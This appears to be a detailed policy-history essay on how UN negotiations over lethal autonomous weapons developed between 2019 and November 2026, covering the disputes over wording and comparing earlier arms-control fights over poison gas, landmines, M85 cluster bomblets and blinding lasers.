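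Campaign organisations have a reason to overstate the danger of AI weapons, just as an arms manufacturer has a reason to overstate a missile's accuracy. They compete for donations and press coverage, which probably come more easily to a group that predicts a catastrophe than to one that predicts a moderate rise in errors. This incentive is not evidence that any particular claim is false.

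## How the competing arguments shaped the text, 2019 to 2026

The GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, on a longer report in 2023 and, in September 2026, on a report with a full set of elements for an instrument. Its chair issued several drafts between the two reports. Comparing the versions shows which words changed, and sometimes which government wanted the change. A delegation loses some goodwill by insisting on a word, so the changes it seeks can reveal more about its priorities than its speeches.

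The record has gaps because delegates did much of the bargaining in private. From the public meetings, readers can often learn only that unnamed "delegations" had concerns. In 2024 Panama and Costa Rica complained that a new draft contained language never discussed in plenary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, the ICRC lamented that most delegations "did not get to see exactly how this sausage was made". In the summer of 2026 the chair held five informal consultations with the parties between the two formal sessions and planned two more for the evenings of the final week, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening day.

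### Words that governments had already accepted

The language from 2019 lasted well. One of the guiding principles, which SIPRI reprinted in its 2020 yearbook, states that accountability cannot pass to machines and that states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. The GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 contains almost the same sentence, as well as the older phrase about a responsible chain of human command and control.

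The chair deliberately used language that governments had already accepted. On 3 September 2026 he explained that he had brought one paragraph into line with the CCW's preamble, to which every party had agreed, and that another was in essence in line with the 2023 report (United Nations transcript). A government that rejected wording it had accepted in 2023 would have to explain what had changed. The 2023 report included limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of an operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

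Guiding principle (h), the line about using new technology to uphold compliance with the law, did not last. The December 2025 text has no provision on the weapons' possible benefits to civilians, and the chair mentioned none when he summarised the final elements. The text refers to civilian harm mainly to justify limits, for instance that states should confine a weapon to a defined perimeter. So the American argument for these weapons shaped a principle in 2019 but had no visible effect on the later provisions. Its supporters did not need a provision on benefits, because an opponent of a treaty gains little from a clause praising autonomous weapons if the clauses restricting them are narrow.

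### A definition that turns on capability

The main sentence defining a lethal autonomous weapon system changed in four places over nine months. The June wording comes from a working paper by the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), and the final wording comes from his EJIL: Talk! blog post, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Part of the definition | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
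|---|---|---|---|
| How the components belong together | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated" components | components "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage" | "can identify, select, and engage" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Result of the attack | not mentioned | not mentioned | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
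| Who does not intervene | "a human operator" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

On 4 September the chair put on record how the group understood "is capable of", which means much the same as "can". According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words govern everything after them, and that neither the purpose engineers designed a system for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them.

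A manufacturer could sell a drone as a remotely piloted aircraft but include a mode in which it hunts for targets by itself when the radio link fails. The manufacturer could say that the drone is not an autonomous weapon under a test of primary function, but it would be one under a test of capability. A broad definition helps those who fear that states would evade a treaty by relabelling their weapons. The chair did not say who had proposed the narrower tests.

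Two of the other changes, the mention of loss of life and the words "a human being", correspond to requests the American delegate made on the opening day of the last session. Other delegations may have wanted the same changes, but these are the closest matches between a public request and the adopted wording, and neither concerns the protection of civilians.

The new phrase "operating together" replaced the idea of functional integration, which had kept loosely connected equipment out of the definition. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the earlier wording. The chair said that the new phrase meant the same and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari disagrees, arguing that in a network of sensors and computers,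 the component that finds a target may differ from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly what the weapon consists of. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then require a legal review. If Sari is right, the group widened its definition, perhaps unintentionally.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair restored the word "identify" in December, and that some observers thought it would narrow the definition. A government might argue, for example, that a drone hunting for launchers falls outside the definition because officers had already identified launchers as the target. The chair therefore added that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The final version also excludes some attacks on a "specific group of targets". On 4 September the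 chair explained that a group is specific if officers pick out a particular formation, but that a weapon is still autonomous if officers give it a category and it finds the members.

States could accept a broad definition partly because it did not yet commit them to anything. The chair's December text allowed for later changes and for excluding "certain types of systems", and in September Turkey relied on a similar caveat in the final version.

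### Judgement, control and care

In 2019 the group mentioned control only as part of the chain of command. By September 2025 the chair's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates were still debating what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025).

Three months later, Acheson reports, the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part with rules specific to autonomous weapons. The move suited both sides. Israel, which holds that no existing law requires human control, no longer had to accept a sentence implying that one does. Treaty supporters kept the phrase, now in the part where a new obligation would go. Legal caution explains this change better than any argument about civilian casualties.

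Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of control. Good faith and care describe a commander's conduct, whereas control describes the relation between people and the weapon. A commander who sends out a drone at four o'clock to hunt for launchers until midnight could meet the American standard by honestly believing that the drone would work and checking it properly, even if nobody could recall it afterwards. Under a control standard, an investigator could ask who was able to limit the search or stop it. The American wording resembles the "good faith" and "due diligence" of the 2023 draft articles.

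Many delegations rejected the proposal as insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law. Governments that disliked "control" argued that the concept was not part of existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the group should judge a safeguard by whether it could meet the challenges of this century, even if its wording was new to the law. The ICRC said that the draft should restate the law, clarify how it applies to these weapons, and add specific measures. These disputes reflected a disagreement about the purpose of the negotiations, since a state that wanted only to restate the law had reason to resist almost any new term.

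Varella links the American position to the government's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk shortly before the session. The timing makes the link plausible, but the United States already preferred "judgement" in 2024, when it referred to "appropriate" human judgement in its submission.

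The majority, which can also block proposals under the consensus rule, rejected the American phrase, and the word "control" stayed. On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch asked that "human" be linked to both "judgment" and "control", in a statement reproduced in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Three days later the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and the chair used the same order the following week. In that order "human" need not apply to "control", which could matter because Russia had written in 2024 that "an upper-level control system" might intervene in place of an operator. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the final report as affirming human control, so each side may have got the meaning it wanted.

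### "Shall", "must" and "should"

In a treaty, "shall" creates an obligation. In a report such as the GGE's, "must" usually signals that an obligation already exists, and "should" makes a recommendation. Delegates argued over these verbs because lawyers may later quote the report as evidence of what governments accept as law. Customary law depends partly on that acceptance, and it binds states that never signed the relevant treaty.

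The dispute over verbs led to the deletion of a whole paragraph. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but let them keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair told observers in January that he had taken this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Some observers called it a loophole, since states would be keeping weapons whose use the law already forbids, and the draft had left out that treaty's reporting duties.

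On 3 September the chair deleted the paragraph. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that the subject might return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia, which wanted the report to cover the risk of such weapons being diverted, said it would have welcomed language on transfers. None of the fifteen delegations that gave first reactions before lunch argued that the paragraph would have led to civilian deaths.

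Using "must" would not have solved the chair's problem. The law of war mainly governs how armies use weapons, and the treaties that forbid manufacture cover particular types, such as chemical weapons and cluster munitions. A general duty not to build an unlawful autonomous weapon would therefore have been largely new. Legal caution is a good explanation for the deletion, but the deleted paragraph was also one of the few that would have changed what states may do. Commercial interest may have contributed. Turkey, which exports armed drones, asked the group to record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share source code or training data.

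Under the 2019 principles, states "must" determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, in accordance with their obligations. The December 2025 draft made these legal reviews one of several things that states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. Observers objected that reviews, testing and training ought to be duties. In March the campaigners proposed deleting the words that described the measures as additional to legal obligations, so that the whole list would become requirements (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026). By September the paragraph on reviews used "must" again. The chair had adjusted several paragraphs to allow for differing national obligations, so the stronger verb imposes little on a state that has no duty to conduct reviews.

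Turkey made that limit explicit on 4 September, before the group adopted the report. Its delegate listed six paragraphs containing "must" and said they applied to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews, and it did not accept that the paragraphs reflected settled customary law. It also understood that the references to control and human judgement did not create a new legal standard or require constant human control. In its view, a weapon could still act on its own within a mission that a person had authorised, including to navigate and protect itself.

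The delegate added that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Turkey thus joined the consensus but rejected Austria's purpose for the text, and neither country's position depended on whether the weapons would save civilians.

### Switching a weapon off

Both sides can present a mechanism that disables a weapon as a way to protect civilians. The United States listed self-destructing munitions first among its examples of humanitarian benefits in 2018, the ICRC wants a person to be able to switch an autonomous weapon off wherever feasible, and the CCW's rules on mines already include self-destruction. The December draft had a clause that could satisfy both sides, which said that states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" contains a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.

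The "and/or" in the December clause would let a state choose a timer without an off switch, although the two protect civilians differently. An operator with an off switch can stop the hunting drone when a bus pulls up beside a launcher. A timer set for midnight only prevents attacks after that, so it does not protect the driver of a water tanker whom the drone mistakes for a target at nine. However, an off switch usually needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and a timer does not. A state that chose only a timer would give up little military freedom and could still truthfully say that it had made the weapon safer.

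Human Rights Watch listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points it wanted the group to keep. It did not mention this ability among the losses after the session, so the clause probably survived in some form. Agreement on the clause is weak evidence that the two sides see the danger the same way, since each could read it as referring to the mechanism it preferred.

### The final night

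In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu thought the GGE might well fail to reach consensus, because states disagreed about how to define these weapons and about human control. The group did reach consensus, but only through concessions. The text was still unfinished on the last evening, so the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that treats the day as continuing until the work is done. The report is dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

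Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the negotiating group cut the references to ethical considerations and to design and development from the final version, along with the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The group also narrowed a reference to international law to humanitarian law alone, which leaves out human rights law. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. A few days later, Austria complained about changes, some of them fundamental, "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

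These accounts come from a campaign organisation and a government that wanted more. On 3 September the American delegate had already described the remaining work as largely "a technical exercise", in which the group should state legal principles accurately and mark clearly what was not law. He pointed out that delegations belonged to different treaties. Most of the cuts fit that description. Ethical considerations are not legal rules, the scope of human rights law in war is disputed, and the chair acknowledged that delegations questioned whether certain terms in the draft were agreed terms of humanitarian law.

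Legal accuracy and national interest favor the same wording here, however, so the text alone is not enough to tell them apart. A state that wants freedom to develop weapons will often find ambitious wording legally imprecise. One partial test is whether it is equally strict about imprecise wording that it likes. The United States had promoted guiding principle (h), which is loosely worded, and this suggests that it demanded more precision when a sentence might restrict it.

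Bargaining power had limits too. Russia and the United States could have refused the report but accepted it, including a broad definition and a requirement of control. Russia conceded little by doing so, because it still held that each government should decide what form human control takes, a position it repeated the following week. Switzerland had warned that the draft of 3 September was already a minimum basis and that further deletions would put the whole package at risk. The group deleted more, but Switzerland and the others still joined. They evidently preferred a weaker report to none, which gave an advantage to any delegation willing to leave without one.

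### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the parties to the CCW endorse the elements at the review conference, which opened on 16 November, and decide by consensus how the group would continue. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate and said that another round of discussion would not settle the open issues. Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages, which could significantly reduce harm under humanitarian law. At least Russia, then, was still making the protective argument in 2026, again alongside a general refusal of new rules.

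More states than ever supported a treaty. After the GGE's last session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, takes the vote as evidence of broad political support for controls.

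Løvold describes two proposals from October. Seven countries from different regions called for twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, suggested fifteen days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. At the conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and the American broadcaster NPR. Before the meeting, the ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year.

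Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the talks went ahead informally. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. In August it had accepted the GGE's rules of procedure only on the understanding that any accusation against a state by a non-governmental participant would void its agreement. These were procedural objections, which a delegation can make without mentioning civilians.

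Russia and the United States were not the only opponents of binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them. France and Germany had both said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, but this left open whether the result would be binding. In November, France called for a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

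Early on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a deal under which the GGE will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under humanitarian law and report back in 2028. Politico reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, and NPR noted that the rules could be binding or optional. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), describes the outcome as opening a path towards an agreement, while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. The ICRC regretted the result.

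The decision combines parts of the rival proposals. Its deadline is the one Schialer had suggested, three years earlier than the American one. The decision also goes slightly beyond the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate "elements". But it replaces Schialer's "draft protocol" with "instrument", the same ambiguous word that had allowed everyone to join in 2023.

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument, who would probably have won a vote. Instead, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. The 70 parties ready to negotiate were also enough to call a separate conference under Article 8, but they settled for the consensus decision.

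## Earlier weapons: gas, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The governments that agreed in November 2026 to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons can draw on earlier negotiations over poison gas, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. In each, someone said that the weapon was more humane than its alternatives or that engineers could remove the danger to civilians. Most of those claims can now be checked against later evidence, which is not yet possible for most AI weapons.

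### Gas

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates discussed a promise not to fire shells filled with poison gas. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed it. According to The Trench, a website about chemical weapons, he argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing superfluous suffering. He said that nobody had yet tested a gas shell properly, and that it made little sense to spare soldiers from choking on gas when a navy could torpedo a ship at midnight and drown its crew. Mahan had no evidence that gas would be humane and claimed only that nobody could rule it out. Similarly, when CNAS asked in 2016 whether better sensors could spare civilians, it answered "Perhaps."

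Other governments accepted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* anyway, but the United States did not sign it. The declaration covers only projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread gas. In April 1915 Germany, which had accepted it, opened cylinders of chlorine near Ypres and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy's trenches. Since a cylinder is not a projectile, German officials could say that they had complied.

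The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that gap by prohibiting any use of poison gas in war. American diplomats had promoted it, and the Senate had unanimously approved similar language in a 1922 treaty. That treaty failed because France objected to its submarine provisions, according to Bunn's *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*. By 1926, however, the protocol's opponents had organised. They included General Amos Fries of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, chemical companies and the American Chemical Society, whose members had called the ban a return to "the old butchery". More surprisingly, they also included veterans, and the American Legion's legislative committee described gas as "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history.

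The best-known argument against banning gas compared death rates. According to a reference article from EBSCO, opponents of a ban often said that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, but only 3% of gas casualties. British figures support the 3% figure. The Trench gives 180,983 British soldiers officially listed as gassed, of whom at most 6,062 (3.3%) died. It also cites a 1935 American article, according to which 24% of soldiers injured by shrapnel or bullets later died, compared with 2% of those injured by gas.

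The American percentages are roughly right, but the word "subsequently" is wrong. Of about 187,600 American casualties from weapons other than gas, some 46,500 died, or just under 25%, but about 34,000 of them died on the battlefield. Among the 153,000 or so who reached a doctor, about 8% died, compared with just under 2% of gas patients. Units also seldom established whether a man found dead under shellfire had breathed gas first, so the gas figures probably miss some deaths. Even after these corrections, the protocol's opponents were correct that a soldier injured by gas was several times less likely to die than one hit by a bullet or a shell fragment.

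The comparison was still a poor guide to what gas would do in another war. American troops had masks, and most of them were exposed to mustard gas, which injures far more people than it kills. Russian troops had worse protection, and by one common estimate about 56,000 of their 475,000 gas casualties died, nearly 12%. A death rate also leaves out survivors with scarred lungs. And armies fired gas alongside high explosive, often to drive men out of shelter, so a soldier injured by gas would not necessarily have been shot otherwise.

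It is hard to say how sincere the argument was. The Chemical Warfare Service needed to justify its existence, and the industry wanted orders, but many of the veterans had experienced gas and gained nothing by defending it. Other soldiers opposed gas. Faith (2010) describes letters and memoirs full of the suffering it caused, and names Peyton March, the army's chief of staff, among its most outspoken opponents. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, wrote to the Senate in support of the protocol.

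In December 1926, the Senate sent the protocol back to committee without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. In the meantime, German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which can kill within minutes. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians without masks. The senators' figures came from trained soldiers exposed to the gases of 1918, so they could not be used to predict the effects of nerve agents or of gas attacks on civilians.

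### Landmines that destroy themselves

Landmines can keep killing people for decades after the army that laid them has left. In the 1990s the United States and several allies proposed solving this technically, with mines that blow themselves up after a set time. The CCW parties adopted this approach in May 1996, when they amended their protocol on mines.

The amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that disables the mine when an essential part, such as a battery, is used up. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as mines after 120 days.

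Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines over a valley and all of them activate. The standard requires at least 9,000 to have exploded within 30 days and allows at most 10 to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 were left after 30 days, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. Ordinary mines would leave the villagers with nearly 10,000 live ones, so the standard would remove about 99.9% of the long-term danger.

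The villagers would still face more than ten dangerous objects, because the 990 disabled mines still contain explosive. A clearance team that cannot tell them from the ten live ones has to treat all 1,000 as live. The rule also allows all 10,000 mines to work during the first month, so an army that scattered a new batch every month could keep the valley mined for years without breaking the rule.

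The arithmetic also depends on the back-up working when the main mechanism does not, but a single cause can disrupt both. The US Army manual *TM 9-1345-203-12* warns soldiers not to use the M86 mine below −25°F (−32°C), because it may destroy itself within five minutes or later than programmed. The limits apply to how a manufacturer has "designed and constructed" the mines, and nobody inspects them to check.

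Other clauses made the rule easier to accept. States could delay applying it to their existing mines for nine years, and China, Russia and Pakistan, which held many older mines, all did so. Mines laid by hand need no self-destruct mechanism if soldiers fence, mark and watch the minefield and clear it before they leave. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need one only "to the extent feasible".

A group of governments led by Canada thought this far too little, so they negotiated a ban outside the CCW and signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The Ottawa treaty prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. During the final negotiations, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the self-destructing mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

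There were several reasons to refuse an exception for self-destructing mines. These mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while they are active, so self-destruction shortens the danger without making them more discriminating. An exception would have let rich countries keep their modern mines while poor ones gave up the only mines they could afford. Campaigners also feared that once one government had an exception, others would demand their own, and that nobody could then say simply that mines were unacceptable.

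The treaty nevertheless uses a technical criterion, defining an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls at people, is therefore legal if a soldier watches and presses the switch, but illegal if the victim sets it off by catching a tripwire. The ICRC's proposed clause on autonomous weapons uses almost the same words as the treaty's definition.

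Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, before wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere pushed them up again. The ban probably contributed to the fall, but so did clearance and the end of several wars. Casualty totals also cannot show how well mines built to the 1996 standard worked in the field, so its figure of one in a thousand remains unconfirmed. Campaigners often repeated an estimate of 110 million buried mines, which later surveys suggested was much too high, so their numbers need the same scrutiny as the generals'.

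Five countries have since left the Ottawa treaty in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia never joined the treaty. Their governments said they would keep respecting IHL and protecting civilians, but they justified leaving mainly by the threat of invasion, not by the availability of safer mines. They remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so its standard again governs which mines they may scatter. When a treaty has no exceptions, a member that feels threatened must either comply fully or leave.

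### The M85 bomblet

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, often called bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, lie on the ground much as mines do. Armies and manufacturers proposed a similar remedy, a second mechanism that would detonate the bomblet if the first failed.

The best-known example was the Israeli M85. An artillery shell releases 49 of them, and the spin of the shell arms their fuzes. Each should explode when it hits the ground. If it does not, a slow-burning charge should detonate it about 15 seconds after it was armed. According to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, the producers' tests showed failure rates of around 1%, which persuaded Norway and other countries to buy the M85. British forces fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003. Their commanders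 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds.

After Israel fired M85 cluster submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, researchers could use evidence from the ground to check claims about their reliability. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study by a bomb-disposal consultant, a Norwegian defence scientist and a Norwegian People's Aid adviser, found much higher failure rates there than in tests.

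| Estimate for the M85 | Basis | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| British assumption, Iraq 2003 | acceptance tests | 0.74% |
| British tests in Norway, 2005 | firing range | 2.3% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 9,408 bomblets on a firing range | 1.11% |
| Iraq, 2003 | one clearance expert's recollection | 4–8% |
| Lebanon, 2006 | searches of three strike sites | 9.6–12.2% |

At the three Lebanese sites, the team found 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or 10.7% overall. The sample is small and excludes strikes that left no duds, because clearance teams knew of the sites only from reports of duds. But the researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them at one site would have raised its rate from 12.2% to 25%. They also showed that a 1% rate was implausible at another site, where a film recorded about 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. At that rate, some 40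 shells would have had to land on the same spot. The exact rate in Lebanon remains uncertain, but it was clearly several times the rate in the tests.

The tests were misleading because they took place on a Norwegian range of flat, hard gravel, where the main fuze nearly always works. Of 9,408 bomblets, only 35 depended on the self-destruct mechanism, which was supposed to protect civilians. It worked in 26 and failed in nine. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%, so the tests provided very little evidence about how well it worked. The mechanism also shared a detonator with the main fuze and could not start unless the bomblet had armed, so one fault could disable both.

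Proving a low failure rate takes many trials even under ideal conditions. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 trials without a failure, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result just under 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a failure. With 10,000 bomblets, the tester could claim a rate below 1% only if no more than 83 failed. The Norwegian test had 104 failures in slightly fewer than 10,000.

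Some governments preferred a measure that made the weapons look safer, the "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds that have fully armed. King and colleagues give the example of 5,000 bomblets that leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%, which would satisfy a 1% limit that Germany proposed in 2007. Norwegian defence researchers tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by tumbling 93 unarmed M85s in a cement mixer. They expected no explosions, but 18 of the duds exploded.

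The M85 was better than earlier bomblets, as its manufacturers claimed. In Lebanon it failed much less often than older American types, although the researchers could not say how much of the difference came from its self-destruct mechanism. One of those types, the M77, had a reported failure rate of 5 to 23% even in tests, according to Human Rights Watch. But the M85's lower failure rate may have encouraged careless use. King and colleagues cite a finding that the promise of few duds "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care, a small example of rebound.

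### The exception that survived

Norway's government told a CCW meeting in 2004 that its bomblets would meet a 1% limit whatever the weather or terrain. When the press reported worse results, the defence minister ordered the 2006 tests, and after the bomblets narrowly failed, the government extended a moratorium on using them. In February 2007, it hosted the first conference of the Oslo Process, which produced a ban outside the CCW. Norway responded to contrary evidence much as a government that sincerely valued the weapon's safety would. But it also had less to lose than a great power, and its defence researchers had concluded that cluster weapons were not indispensable.

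The M85 study appeared at the process's Vienna conference in December 2007. Several American allies wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, writes that the study made a strong impression on many delegates. New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, who chaired the talks on definitions, then asked the supporters of each exception to explain its effect on civilians, in open meetings where campaigners and the Red Cross could reply. He often asked Colin King, who co-wrote the study, for a technical opinion. Borrie, who clearly sympathised with the ban, thought that most of the proposed criteria were pretexts for keeping existing stocks.

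The convention adopted in Dublin in May 2008 does not exempt a munition just because it is reliable or has a self-destruct mechanism. It does exempt a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Riordan explains in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* that the clause was aimed at advanced weapons that sense and destroy armoured vehicles. The German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS, each with two submunitions, qualify for the exemption. Britain gave up its M85s along with the rest of its cluster munitions, which Petrova describes as a case of rhetorical entrapment.

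So negotiators with a strong humanitarian purpose exempted a weapon that finds its own target. They could do so because the exemption relied on the number and weight of the submunitions, which anybody can check, and not on a claim about how well the sensors worked. A shell with two submunitions cannot cover a field with duds, whatever its failure rate. King and colleagues pointed out that testing such weapons in statistically useful numbers would be prohibitively expensive. The American CBU-105, which the United States praised in its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, also uses sensors but scatters 40 small warheads, so the convention bans it. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2011) objected that the treaty would ban newer American weapons that had proved more accurate and reliable than older ones. The objection describes the rule fairly, because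 the rule puts the number and weight of submunitions before performance.

### The failed protocol of 2011

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed outside the convention, and in 2011 the parties to the CCW tried to agree on a weaker protocol that would bind them. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted later ones, with up to twelve years to comply. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, the American delegate said the ban alone would cover more than two million weapons in US stocks. Four years after the study of the M85, two US senators defended a 1% failure rate, already American policy, as "the most accurate measurement of humanitarian impact".

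Supporters of the Oslo treaty objected that the draft protocol would approve weapons they had just banned. The French delegate, Eric Danon, replied that the protocol would affect four to five times as many cluster munitions as the Oslo treaty alone, according to the CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). He compared it to a ceiling on emissions, which does not legitimise pollution up to the ceiling. An unnamed diplomat quoted by Arms Control Today doubted that scrapping old cluster munitions would save lives, since their owners were unlikely to use them.

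On the last afternoon, the United States offered amendments that removed the rules on use, in response to the complaint that the draft authorised it. Costa Rica replied for fifty states that the new text added no humanitarian value, because it would still permit the production of harmful weapons and no longer regulated their use. The president found no consensus, and the protocol failed. Governments that wanted stricter rules had used the consensus requirement to stop a weaker protocol. In November 2026 treaty supporters made the opposite choice on autonomous weapons, but they had no stronger treaty to protect.

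Nobody can know what the protocol would have achieved. Russia has since fired cluster munitions in Ukraine on a large scale, and Ukraine has fired them too. The Pentagon had a voluntary humanitarian policy to stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above 1% by the end of 2018, but it dropped the deadline in 2017 because it had no replacements ready. In 2023 it sent Ukraine older cluster shells that it said failed no more than 2.35% of the time.

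The claim that engineers have solved the problem has also come back. When Lithuania announced its withdrawal from the Oslo treaty in 2024, it cited "significant advancements" and improved self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, replied that no cluster munition on sale or in development would meaningfully change the study's conclusions, and that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon.

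### Blinding lasers

By the late 1980s, several armies were developing lasers that could damage eyes at long range. In 1988 American military lawyers concluded that using a laser against soldiers would be lawful because the injury was no worse than those other weapons cause. Defenders of the weapon said it was better to be blind than dead. The ICRC gathered eye specialists and military experts, who explained that laser damage to the retina would usually be permanent and that bullets and shells rarely blind people. Much of this evidence came from accidents and experiments because there were no battlefield victims.

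In 1995 the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser and renounced weapons designed to blind people permanently. That October, the CCW parties adopted the protocol banning them. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but does not cover blindness that is a side effect of a legitimate use of lasers. Armies therefore kept their rangefinders, target markers and dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only briefly. American soldiers later used dazzlers at checkpoints in Iraq to stop drivers they might otherwise have shot, and the protocol allows for the argument that such use protects people.

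No army is known to have used a permanently blinding laser as a regular weapon since the 1995 ban. The ban may be part of the reason, but armies might have lost interest anyway, because protective goggles are cheap and guided missiles do more damage. In a smaller incident in 2018, the United States accused China of aiming lasers at its aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring two airmen, which China denied. Delegates in 1995 could name both the device and the injury, which makes Rosert and Sauer's warning that autonomy leaves no distinctive wound especially relevant here.

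### When a technical fix was enough

The defenders of these weapons were usually right on some measure. Gas killed a smaller share of its casualties than shells did, the M85 left fewer duds than older bomblets, and most people would rather be blinded than killed. Opponents won when they persuaded governments that another measure mattered more. Proof that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians per attack would probably not end the argument in Geneva, because delegates could still raise the number of attacks, responsibility and dignity.

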